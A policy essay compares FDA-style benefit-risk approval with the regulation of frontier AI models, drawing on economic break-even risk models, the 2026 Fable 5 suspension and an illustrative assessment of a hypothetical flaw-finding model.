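1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission. It describes the model's expected abilities and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
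3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states the conditions under which the developer may release it.

Salvador's regulator would not consider whether anyone needs the model, just as an aircraft regulator does not consider whether passengers need to travel. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar test even earlier, before training. Regulators might eventually have to approve some training runs in advance, and would do so only if they were sure that the risks were low enough.

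These proposals adopt the FDA's power to refuse a product but not its weighing of benefits. The exception is *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) by the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. It argues that regulators should examine safety and effectiveness together, and that the lack of agreement on what counts as effective AI is a good starting point for regulation.

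### A defined use and group of users

A drug's indication gives FDA reviewers a question they can answer, because it specifies which patients to consider and which treatments to compare. It doesn't describe everyone who will take the drug, since doctors can prescribe it for other conditions and opioids reach people who never had a prescription.

A frontier model has no indication, the specific use for which a drug is approved. One customer plans a wedding with it while another searches a power company's software for flaws. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* points out that makers of general-purpose AI seldom make specific, testable claims. Every patient on a drug also takes the same molecule, whereas companies retrain AI models on their own data and connect them to new tools, which can change the risk. Carpenter and Ezell note that this makes it unclear what counts as a new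 product and whether an accident with one version is good evidence about the others.

Weighing benefits against risks works for AI with a fixed job. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Most have fixed algorithms whose performance reviewers can assess. AI Now therefore thinks the FDA's approach suits applications better than the underlying models, whose possible harms may be impossible to list in advance. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) likewise recommends that regulators focus on how people use AI and its effects.

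A regulator could weigh an AI model's benefits without adding up every use. If safeguards can block dangerous biology without affecting wedding planning, the regulator can leave the value of wedding planning out of the comparison. It only has to ask what a particular group, such as vaccine researchers, would gain from the blocked abilities, and what might go wrong if that group had them. This is close to assessing a drug for a particular indication. But a regulator that looked only at applications would miss dangers that come with the whole model, such as loss of control or theft of the model's weights.

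### Benefits shown in trials before sale

Even for drugs, proof of benefit came late. The first federal drug law, in 1906, only let the government act against products already on the market. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze. It had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died, as Salvador recounts, and the next year Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe. Companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, so for 24 years the government had a safety test for new drugs without a full test of their benefits.

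The present drug approval system has gaps too. The FDA sometimes approves a drug on indirect evidence, as it first did with lecanemab, and relies on later studies to confirm the benefit. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

AI developers don't have to prove any benefit, and in 2024 AI Now found that clear evidence of specific benefits was lacking. The evidence is now better, at least in computer security. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 security flaws, which it fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in version 148.

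A repaired flaw is much better evidence of benefit than a count of users. But Mozilla didn't run a controlled trial. It searched different versions of the browser and may have searched harder the second time, so we can't conclude that Mythos Preview is twelve times as good as Opus 4.6 at finding flaws.

A trial could measure some benefits of an AI model within weeks, which partly answers the objection that trials take too long. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Out of Control, says that a typical drug needs 10–15 years of development, whereas AI models often last only 10–15 months. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug is slow because it has to wait for patients to decline. A trial of flaw-finding could give some security teams the new model and others the old one, and count what each group repairs in two weeks. Other benefits, such as new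 medicines, would take years to appear, so a regulator would have to guess at them or leave them out.

Evidence may also be lacking partly because nobody has asked for it. AI Now makes a similar point about medicine, quoting Amy Kapczynski, one of its advisers on the project, who says people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

### Risks that fall on the people who benefit

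An adult who takes natalizumab for multiple sclerosis accepts the risk of a brain infection in exchange for fewer relapses, and can refuse the drug. Vaccines fit this pattern less well, because parents decide for healthy infants and some of the benefit goes to other people's children. Opioids fit it badly when they harm people who never took them.

This condition holds less well for AI, whose harms can fall on people who don't use it. If a model had 300 million users, more than 95% of the people who might die in a pandemic started with its help would not be among them. Less drastic harms can also fall on nonusers. AI Now distinguishes an AI system's users from its subjects, the people it is used on, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with software. Subjects often don't know that the system exists. Patients also have doctors who must act in their interest and insurers that can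 refuse to pay for a useless drug, while few people play comparable roles in AI.

But non-users benefit too. Mythos Preview has made Firefox safer for everyone who browses with it, including people who have never heard of the model. Governments also let some people impose risks on others when the activity is useful enough, as the EPA does with pesticides. So the lack of consent is not a reason to ignore benefits altogether.

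A subscriber to an AI model can accept the risk of bad advice, but not the risk of an epidemic on their neighbours' behalf. Only a public body has any claim to decide whether to accept that risk for everyone. It should probably give little weight to subscribers' convenience when the people in danger get nothing in return.

### Harm that is limited and countable

Suppose a drug has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of killing each person who takes it. If a million people take it, about 1,000 will die, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100, but an alert regulator can stop sales after the first few dozen deaths. Suppose instead that an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a single disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is again 1,000. But 999 times out of 1,000 nobody dies, so the regulator can learn almost nothing from a clean record, and in the remaining case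 the regulator gets the evidence only after a million people have died.

Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely and how severe it will be. Some biological products could cause harm that spreads from person to person, but specialists usually know at least some of the warning signs.

Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of ignorance about frontier AI. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, while under "radical uncertainty" they can't even complete the list. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI model to find its weaknesses, has a similar limitation because people mostly test for what they have already imagined.

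Weighing benefits against risks may not work if the worst outcome is bad enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would make the harm appear infinitely severe, so no benefit could outweigh it. Carpenter and Ezell resist this conclusion, arguing that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible rule, and that regulators who consider the worst case should also consider how people would respond to it.

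Much of the harm from AI is ordinary, such as fraud losses, break-ins and wrong diagnoses. Regulators can count these harms and weigh them against benefits, much as they do with drugs. They would do better to leave rare catastrophes out of that calculation, because one guess about a catastrophe could outweigh all the careful measurements.

### A product that the regulator can withdraw

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). To ensure compliance, the company disabled both models for all customers. It had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

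No drug regulator could withdraw a product that fast. In 1937 the FDA had to send out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the poisoned medicine. Fable 5 can be withdrawn so quickly because it runs on computers that Anthropic controls. But an attacker who has already used such a model to find a flaw still knows about it after the model goes offline, and customers who depend on the model lose it without warning. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over what it called a narrow problem with the safeguards. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the government follows a fair process set out in law.

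Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the law to make developers and hosting sites, such as Hugging Face, restrict or retire models that prove harmful. That would prevent new downloads from those sites, but people would keep the copies they already had. The closest comparison among drugs is Elevidys, a gene therapy that can't be stopped once a patient has received it, but the FDA can still protect people who haven't received it yet.

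Whether a developer can withdraw a dangerous model can reverse the benefit-risk verdict. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of doing 20 units of good a year for three years, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and doing 300 units of harm a year. The expected good is 54 units. If the developer can withdraw a dangerous model after a month, the expected harm is 2.5 units, and the release looks worthwhile. If people can keep running the model for all three years, the expected harm rises to 90 units, and the release no longer looks worthwhile.

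Supporters of open models can reply that permanence is also a benefit. A bank abroad that had relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight, whereas no government can switch off an open model running on the bank's own computers. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that restrictions like the one in June will discourage people from relying on American companies, and he fears that Chinese ones will take over the market. Permanence is a good argument for publishing models whose worst likely harm is modest, but if a model could help someone start an epidemic, permanence also means that no government can switch off the attacker's copy.

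### A judge independent of the seller

No drug company can approve its own drug, although the FDA, which makes that decision, is less independent of the industry than it looks. AI Now cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and must report to companies on how it spent the money. Scott Gottlieb, the commissioner who had Opana ER taken off the market, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation from the FDA.

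AI developers can mostly decide for themselves whether the benefits of their work justify the risks, as Anthropic does. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to end this arrangement. Its letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

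Several politicians were already working on this. Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Adam Schiff favoured independent monitors inside the companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Under a bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, private auditors licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would check developers. A company that failed to report a hazard the auditors found would face a penalty of $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions.

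A judge also needs enough staff and expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a rule requiring tests before release will be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry them out. By comparison, US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. The tests may also need cloud computers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all sell AI products. But there are only about five frontier developers to watch, and the Institute suggests that for so few, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

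A government can judge badly too. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the informal reviews of 2026 may have been worse than an "FDA for AI". Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks it would at least give companies technical reasons and a chance to appeal. When officials stopped Fable 5, nobody outside knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. The officials were not selling the model, but the public could not tell whether they had weighed its benefits at all. FDA reviewers must record their reasons in the Benefit-Risk Framework, and this requirement may matter as much as their independence.

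### When one ability brings both the benefit and the danger

In some drugs, as in AI models that find software flaws, the benefit and the danger have the same source. Natalizumab keeps immune cells out of the brain, which prevents MS relapses but also gives the virus behind PML a chance to multiply there. Doctors can test a patient's blood for signs of the virus. Screening people who want access to an AI model also has to account for deception, because an attacker may pose as a defender.

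A more capable model is more useful to both attackers and defenders, so a test of its ability can't show whether it will do more good or harm. That depends largely on who gets it first and how fast they act. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a bank's software. If the bank gets the model a month before attackers do and repairs 95 of the flaws, the attackers are left with 5. If both get it on the same day, the attackers can exploit any flaw the bank hasn't yet repaired, and they may need only one.

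A release can therefore help some defenders and harm others. Mozilla has engineers who can check and fix hundreds of flaws. A small clinic may have nobody to run the model or even install the repairs, so a public release may leave it worse off even though its software has no new flaws. An assessor who counted only the flaws Mozilla fixed would miss any harm to the clinic.

Giving the model only to selected defenders helps but leaves gaps. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Scientific American that the United States becomes less safe if its allies' banks can't get the best tools. Attackers can break into a weaker foreign partner and reach American systems from there.

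### The case for counting benefits

People can die when a regulator withholds approval. Out of Control, which continues an argument that Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made against AI licensing in 2023, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. The article reports expert estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to this group of drugs, and calls such victims an "invisible graveyard". It concludes that any safety evaluation of an AI model must count the benefits that people lose while they wait, such as faster diagnoses and earlier discovery of new drugs.

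The principle is right, but the size of the loss depends on how long the delay lasts and how much better the new model is than those already on sale. If the new model would save 10,000 more lives a year than its predecessor, a six-week delay would lead to about 1,150 more deaths and a three-year delay to 30,000. The propranolol delay is therefore a better argument against slow reviews than against reviewing at all. Experts could estimate the deaths from that delay because they knew how much the drug helped patients, but nobody knows how much a frontier model would help people.

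In cybersecurity, the losses are easier to see. After the June order, dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions, which they said could slow the people who repair flaws before hackers exploit them. Swire thinks their argument has merit, and that banks and other operators of critical infrastructure should use the best AI to scan their own systems.

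Anthropic made a similar argument for launching Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biological questions. Developing a more precise filter would have taken weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Most users got the model's benefits sooner, but biologists had some harmless uses blocked until Anthropic rewrote the filter to allow more of them.

Some of the industry's critics also want regulators to count benefits. AI Now holds that AI will always carry potential harms, so regulators have to ask whether the benefits outweigh them. But it wants developers to show what those benefits are, so a regulator could refuse a model for lack of evidence. Out of Control would have regulators count likely benefits before anyone has demonstrated them, so they would not need to wait for that evidence. The two approaches could lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

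### The case against counting them

The company that sells a model knows the most about it and gains the most from describing it favourably. AI Now complains of "breezy assertions that AI is inherently innovative" and warns against measuring benefits mainly by profit or growth. Drug companies have the same incentive to exaggerate, but the FDA can compare their claims with trial results. Without trials, a benefit test may favour whichever developer makes the most persuasive claims. A developer can easily promise a cure within five years, and the model will have been on sale for years by the time the promise fails.

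A separate objection is that people exposed to a risk of catastrophe have not consented to it. Even if the benefits are real, they may reasonably ask why other people's gains should justify the risk. In its letter, ARI describes the risks of the most advanced systems as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" and asks for enforceable safety standards. It does not suggest that a model's usefulness could excuse a failure to meet them. Hinton similarly demands that companies prove their products safe. But bystanders also never agreed to go without better medicines or safer software, which weakens this objection.

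A firm limit may also withstand pressure better than a fresh judgment about each product. Mowshowitz argues this about the companies' own thresholds, but officials face pressure too. Schiff says that Congress has already failed once by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. A regulator with a broad duty to "consider benefits" would hear constantly from the industry about those benefits and rarely from the people its products might harm.

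But firm limits can also give way, as the limit on food additives did for saccharin. Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale after private talks with the White House, according to Londoño, so commercial interests could have influenced the decision even though no rule mentioned benefits. If officials will consider a model's usefulness anyway, the public is better off when they have to say so and show their evidence. They could already do that for some benefits. Mozilla's list of repaired flaws, for example, doesn't depend on Anthropic's word.

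## How much catastrophic risk could AI's benefits justify?

Economists have measured AI's benefits and the risk of human extinction on a single scale, which the FDA declined to do even for pain relief and liver damage. The highest acceptable risk in their models ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending on the assumptions. Much of the difference comes from the value assigned to extra income and longer lives.

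### The break-even risk

Suppose the future is worth U₀ if nobody builds advanced AI, and U₁ if somebody builds it and all goes well. There is also a probability d that the AI kills everyone, an outcome worth zero. Building it is better than never building it if

(1 − d) × U₁ > U₀

The two sides are equal when

d = 1 − U₀/U₁

This value of d is the break-even risk, the probability of harm at which expected benefits equal expected harms. If the future is worth 100 without AI and 125 with it, the break-even risk is 1 − 100/125, or 20%. If AI raises the value only to 105, the break-even risk is about 5%.

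If the catastrophe leaves survivors whose future is worth 50, the break-even risk in the first example rises to 25/75, or 33%, because going ahead safely gains people 25 points and a catastrophe leaves them 75 points below that safe outcome. If the catastrophe is worse than extinction and counts as −100, the break-even risk falls to 11%.

The formula compares building AI now with never building it. Even a risk below break-even may not be worth taking if people could get the same benefits more safely by waiting.

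### More income or longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Society can choose how long to run it before switching it off.

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year puts 1% of that value at risk, a loss equal to 6% of consumption, in return for 10% more consumption, so society should keep it running. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption, and they should switch the AI off once the ratio reaches ten.

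How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society would then run the AI for 40 years, until people consumed 55 times as much as now, and accept a 33% total risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk of extinction is 4%.

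The result is just as sensitive to the size of the risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, using the AI for another year brings an expected loss equivalent to 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%, so society should never switch it on, even under logarithmic utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

Richer people would also accept less risk. If utility diminishes more steeply, an average American would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for this growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept only 0.8%.

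In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. AI either raises growth to 10% or makes everyone infinitely rich immediately, and it may also double life expectancy. Jones gets these break-even risks:

| What AI brings | Each doubling of consumption adds almost as much as the last | Half as much | A quarter as much |
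|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite wealth | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth and doubled life expectancy | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

The middle column shows why even infinite wealth may justify little risk. On its scale, an average American's well-being is 6 a year, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, the break-even risk would be 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, after discounting later benefits, so the break-even risk is only 7.1%.

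The value of longer lives has no such ceiling, because a second century of life can be as good as the first. Extinction and better medicine both change how long people live, so they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". Doubling life expectancy therefore raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to 29%, far more than infinite wealth does.

Jones doubts the first column because, with exactly logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. If he is right, the prospect of AI making people rich can justify an extinction risk of only a few per cent. The prospect of much longer lives could justify a far higher risk, but Jones assumes, without offering evidence, that AI would double life expectancy.

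### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also spend money on making AI safer. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) builds a model on this figure, assuming a 1% extinction risk over ten years. In the model, spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

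In the March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million runs with varied assumptions, the best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the runs.

These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk of extinction by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The draft seems to count one year's spending instead of ten. A weaker version of the argument still holds. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Nobody knows whether safety research can do that, but the required reduction is small compared with the risks that many AI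 researchers estimate in surveys.

### Adopting AI slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, add the option of adopting AI in some sectors before others. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. People don't know at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes them more confident that none will come.

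In their main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability that it is dangerous to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. The harm in each sector is one to five times the sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. The best policy starts with the least dangerous sectors and takes about 40 years to reach the rest.

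That result is for a technology that raises growth by 0.6 percentage points. If the technology raises growth by 1.8 points instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Surprisingly, the better technology calls for slower adoption, partly because the model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of it.

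Companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the harm. They might even start in the wrong sectors. AI-made disinformation, for example, could make money for a social media company even if it were disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use separately in each sector or, if regulators can't do that, keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a similar problem with investment. Individual investors ignore the risk they add for everyone, so a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can leave people better off.

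The 40- and 60-year figures assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. If they learn mainly through use, some early experiments make sense, as the two economists acknowledge. A decade without a catastrophe from weak AI models may also be poor evidence about the safety of a much stronger one.

### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for faster development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

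Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

These figures again compare launching now with never launching. The next model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. If the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%. Waiting longer is no better in the model because another year would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, while about the same share of people would die of ordinary causes and miss their chance of a longer life.

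The acceptable risk is lower if people care less about the distant future. With an initial risk of 50% and no progress on safety, the best choice in the model is to launch at once if every year of life counts equally, but never to launch if each year counts 3% less than the one before. Bostrom also concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Simply adding up expected years of life makes that gamble break even, so this method overstates the risk many people would take.

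More detailed versions of the model favour developing the technology quickly and then, once researchers have the real system to test, pausing for months or a few years before full use. Bostrom warns that a pause can backfire, for instance by pushing the work into military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Future people and consent

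In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects angrily that Bostrom's calculation counts only existing people, although Bostrom's earlier work gave enormous weight to everyone who might live later. Bostrom's paper openly leaves those future people for later study, but Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chose to publish first.

Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the break-even risk. In Jones's model, the extra weight lowers the break-even risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the extra weight raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. The 91% figure assumes that births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones gets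 50%.

All three results leave out the option of waiting. Suppose humanity could otherwise last a million years. A century's delay would use up 0.01% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. Someone who counts future people equally should therefore accept very long delays if they make AI even slightly safer.

That reasoning can also require almost any sacrifice from people alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments therefore can't base policy on it, and don't need to. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the present generation's lives, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

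Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying soon for the chance to live to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to support building superintelligence before anyone does it. Researchers could ask people what risk they would accept, as they asked patients with multiple sclerosis, though a life of 1,000 years is much harder to imagine than fewer relapses. Even after a majority vote, people's interests would conflict, because the old and the sick have more to gain from speed than the young do.

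### Guesses and unlimited harm

The probabilities in all these models are guesses. Jones (2025) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that such models also assume that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people.

A break-even risk is useful even when nobody knows the true risk, because it shows how precise an estimate has to be. If the break-even risk is 0.1%, people who put the danger at 2% and people who put it at 20% can agree not to proceed. If it is 5%, the first group would proceed and the second would not. Several of Jones's break-even risks fall in the range where experts disagree.

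The economist Martin Weitzman described a deeper problem in his work on climate change. Suppose each step up in severity makes a disaster ten times as harmful but only five times less likely. Each step then adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, and the total has no limit. Society would have to give up almost any benefit to avoid such a risk.

Jones avoids this by valuing extinction at zero, which limits how much people can lose. That is reasonable, since people cannot lose more than everything they value. But someone has to choose how much "everything" is worth, and Weitzman concluded that the result depends heavily on that choice. Benefits can also dominate the calculation, as infinite wealth does under logarithmic utility.

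One alternative is to ignore averages and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that regulators should usually avoid maximin, because following it can mean giving up large benefits to prevent something very unlikely. He thinks the rule can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic and regulators can avoid that outcome without sacrificing too much.

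AI as a whole probably fails the last condition if it could save many lives. Maximin may not settle the choice anyway, since a world without AI could also end in a pandemic or a nuclear war. The rule applies much better to a delay of a few weeks for further tests, because little is lost by waiting.

### From AI as a whole to a single model

A break-even risk for AI as a whole, such as Jones's 4.9%, would be a total across all developers, so a developer can't apply it to its next product alone. If 20 releases each carried an independent 1% risk of extinction, the combined risk would be about 18%. To keep the total to 4.9%, each release could carry only about 0.25%.

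The benefits of one release are also much smaller than those of AI as a whole. Suppose a new model would make every year 0.1% better for everyone on Earth, and people have 40 years left on average. A three-month delay would reduce the value of their remaining lives by 1 part in 160,000. Extra tests would justify that delay if they lowered the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 160,000. If the disaster would kill a million people, about 1 in 8,000 of the world's population, the tests would have to lower its probability by more than 5 percentage points.

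Such a calculation shows a decision-maker which numbers matter, but the economic models can't supply them. They don't estimate how much better one AI model is than another, how likely it is to cause a disaster, or whether a competitor would release something similar anyway. Most of them also treat AI as all-or-nothing, whereas a developer can block a dangerous ability or limit it to vetted users. Acemoglu and Lensman's model comes closest to representing that choice, because its regulator can hold the technology back in the most dangerous sectors and allow it elsewhere.

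*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that counting only consumption, utility or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good. But even the effect on survival is hard to estimate for a single release. Jones's results suggest that a developer who wants to justify a risk of catastrophe should first show how many lives its model would save or lengthen, since higher incomes alone justify so little risk.

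## How could an AI model's benefits and dangers be formally assessed?

A regulator judging a single AI model would have to choose how to release it, if at all, rather than whether to have AI in general. Ferret, a model invented for this example, is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Its developer could sell it to everyone, sell it only to vetted defenders (banks, hospitals, power companies and the people who maintain widely used software), or not release it. An assessor could compare these options by adapting the rows of the FDA's Benefit-Risk Framework. The numbers for Ferret are also invented and cover one year, after which the assessor expects competitors to have caught up.

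### Filling in the rows

The first row is the need, which for a drug would be the disease. In the example, 1,000 criminal groups each attempt 50 attacks a year on flawed software. Of these, 4% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, so the damage totals $10 billion a year.

The second row is the best models already available, which correspond to existing treatments in drug approval. Defenders and attackers both use them, so the assessor counts only the repairs defenders would not have made without Ferret and the damage attackers would not have done without it. The assessor leaves out Ferret's help with ordinary programming, because rival models are just as good at it.

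The third row shows the added benefit. Defenders would repair 10,000 more serious flaws than they would with existing models if everyone can use Ferret, or 6,000 more if only vetted defenders can. Each unrepaired flaw has a 2% chance of letting in an attack that does $5 million of damage, so each repair is worth $100,000 on average.

The fourth row is the danger that Ferret adds once safeguards are in place. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack using the same four factors as the first row: the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They estimated each factor for attackers who made little or no use of AI, then estimated how it would change if the attackers had AI that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. In seven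 of the nine models, the AI of the time increased the expected damage. For Ferret, the assessor would instead start from attackers who already use today's AI models.

If a public release raised each of the four factors by 1.5%, the damage from ordinary attacks would rise by about 6%, or $600 million. With vetted access, impostors and stolen accounts would add only $30 million.

The assessor must also consider a catastrophe, such as an attack that cuts off a large region's electricity for weeks and kills hundreds of people. In this example, the catastrophe costs $100 billion, including the value placed on the deaths. Public release adds a 1 in 500 chance of it happening during the year, and vetted access adds a 1 in 10,000 chance.

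| | Public release | Vetted defenders only | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added benefit | $1,000 million | $600 million | 0 |
| Added danger: ordinary attacks | $600 million | $30 million | 0 |
| Added danger: catastrophe | $200 million | $10 million | 0 |
| **Benefit minus danger** | **+$200 million** | **+$560 million** | **0** |

The last row of the framework is for conclusions. Public release does more good than harm, so a regulator who asked only whether the benefits outweigh the risks would allow it. But vetted access is better, because it keeps 60% of the benefit and avoids 95% of the danger. An AI regulator should therefore compare kinds of release with one another, as well as with no release.

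Even an unreleased Ferret could be stolen from its developer's computers. That risk exists under all three options, so it doesn't affect the comparison unless the developer is willing to delete the model.

### Which assumptions reverse the choice?

Without the risk of catastrophe, vetted access would be worth $570 million. A 0.57% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe would cancel this out. This break-even risk is 57 times the estimate in the example, so the assessor can be badly wrong about the catastrophe and still be right to prefer vetted access to no release. For public release, the break-even risk is 0.4%, only twice the estimate. Even with no risk of catastrophe, public release would be worth only $400 million, less than vetted access.

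Other assumptions matter more. The figures in this table are in millions of dollars:

| Changed assumption | Public release | Vetted only | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +200 | +560 | Vetted only |
| The catastrophe would cost $1 trillion | −1,600 | +470 | Vetted only |
| Vetted defenders repair only 2,000 flaws | +200 | +160 | Public release |
| Attackers already have an equally good model | +1,000 | +600 | Public release |
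| Vetting fails, and attackers use Ferret as freely as if it were public | +200 | −200 | Public release |
| Defenders make only 5% of the expected repairs | −750 | −10 | No release |

The scenario in the fourth row could occur if a foreign company published a model as good as Ferret and criminals used it, while banks' own rules barred them from using it. The fifth row shows that a failed restriction can be worse than either alternative, because attackers get the model and most defenders don't. In the last row, Ferret finds many flaws but hardly anyone repairs them, so it does almost no good.

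A small change in the estimates would also reverse the conclusion about public release. If each of the four factors rises by 2% instead of 1.5%, ordinary attacks do about $820 million of extra damage, and public release becomes slightly worse than no release. Nobody can estimate the factors that precisely. Nine security experts who gave estimates for one of Murray and colleagues' models disagreed widely, especially about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and publish them so that experts can find out where they disagree. For Ferret, the calculation is good enough to support vetted access but not to settle whether public release would be better than no release.

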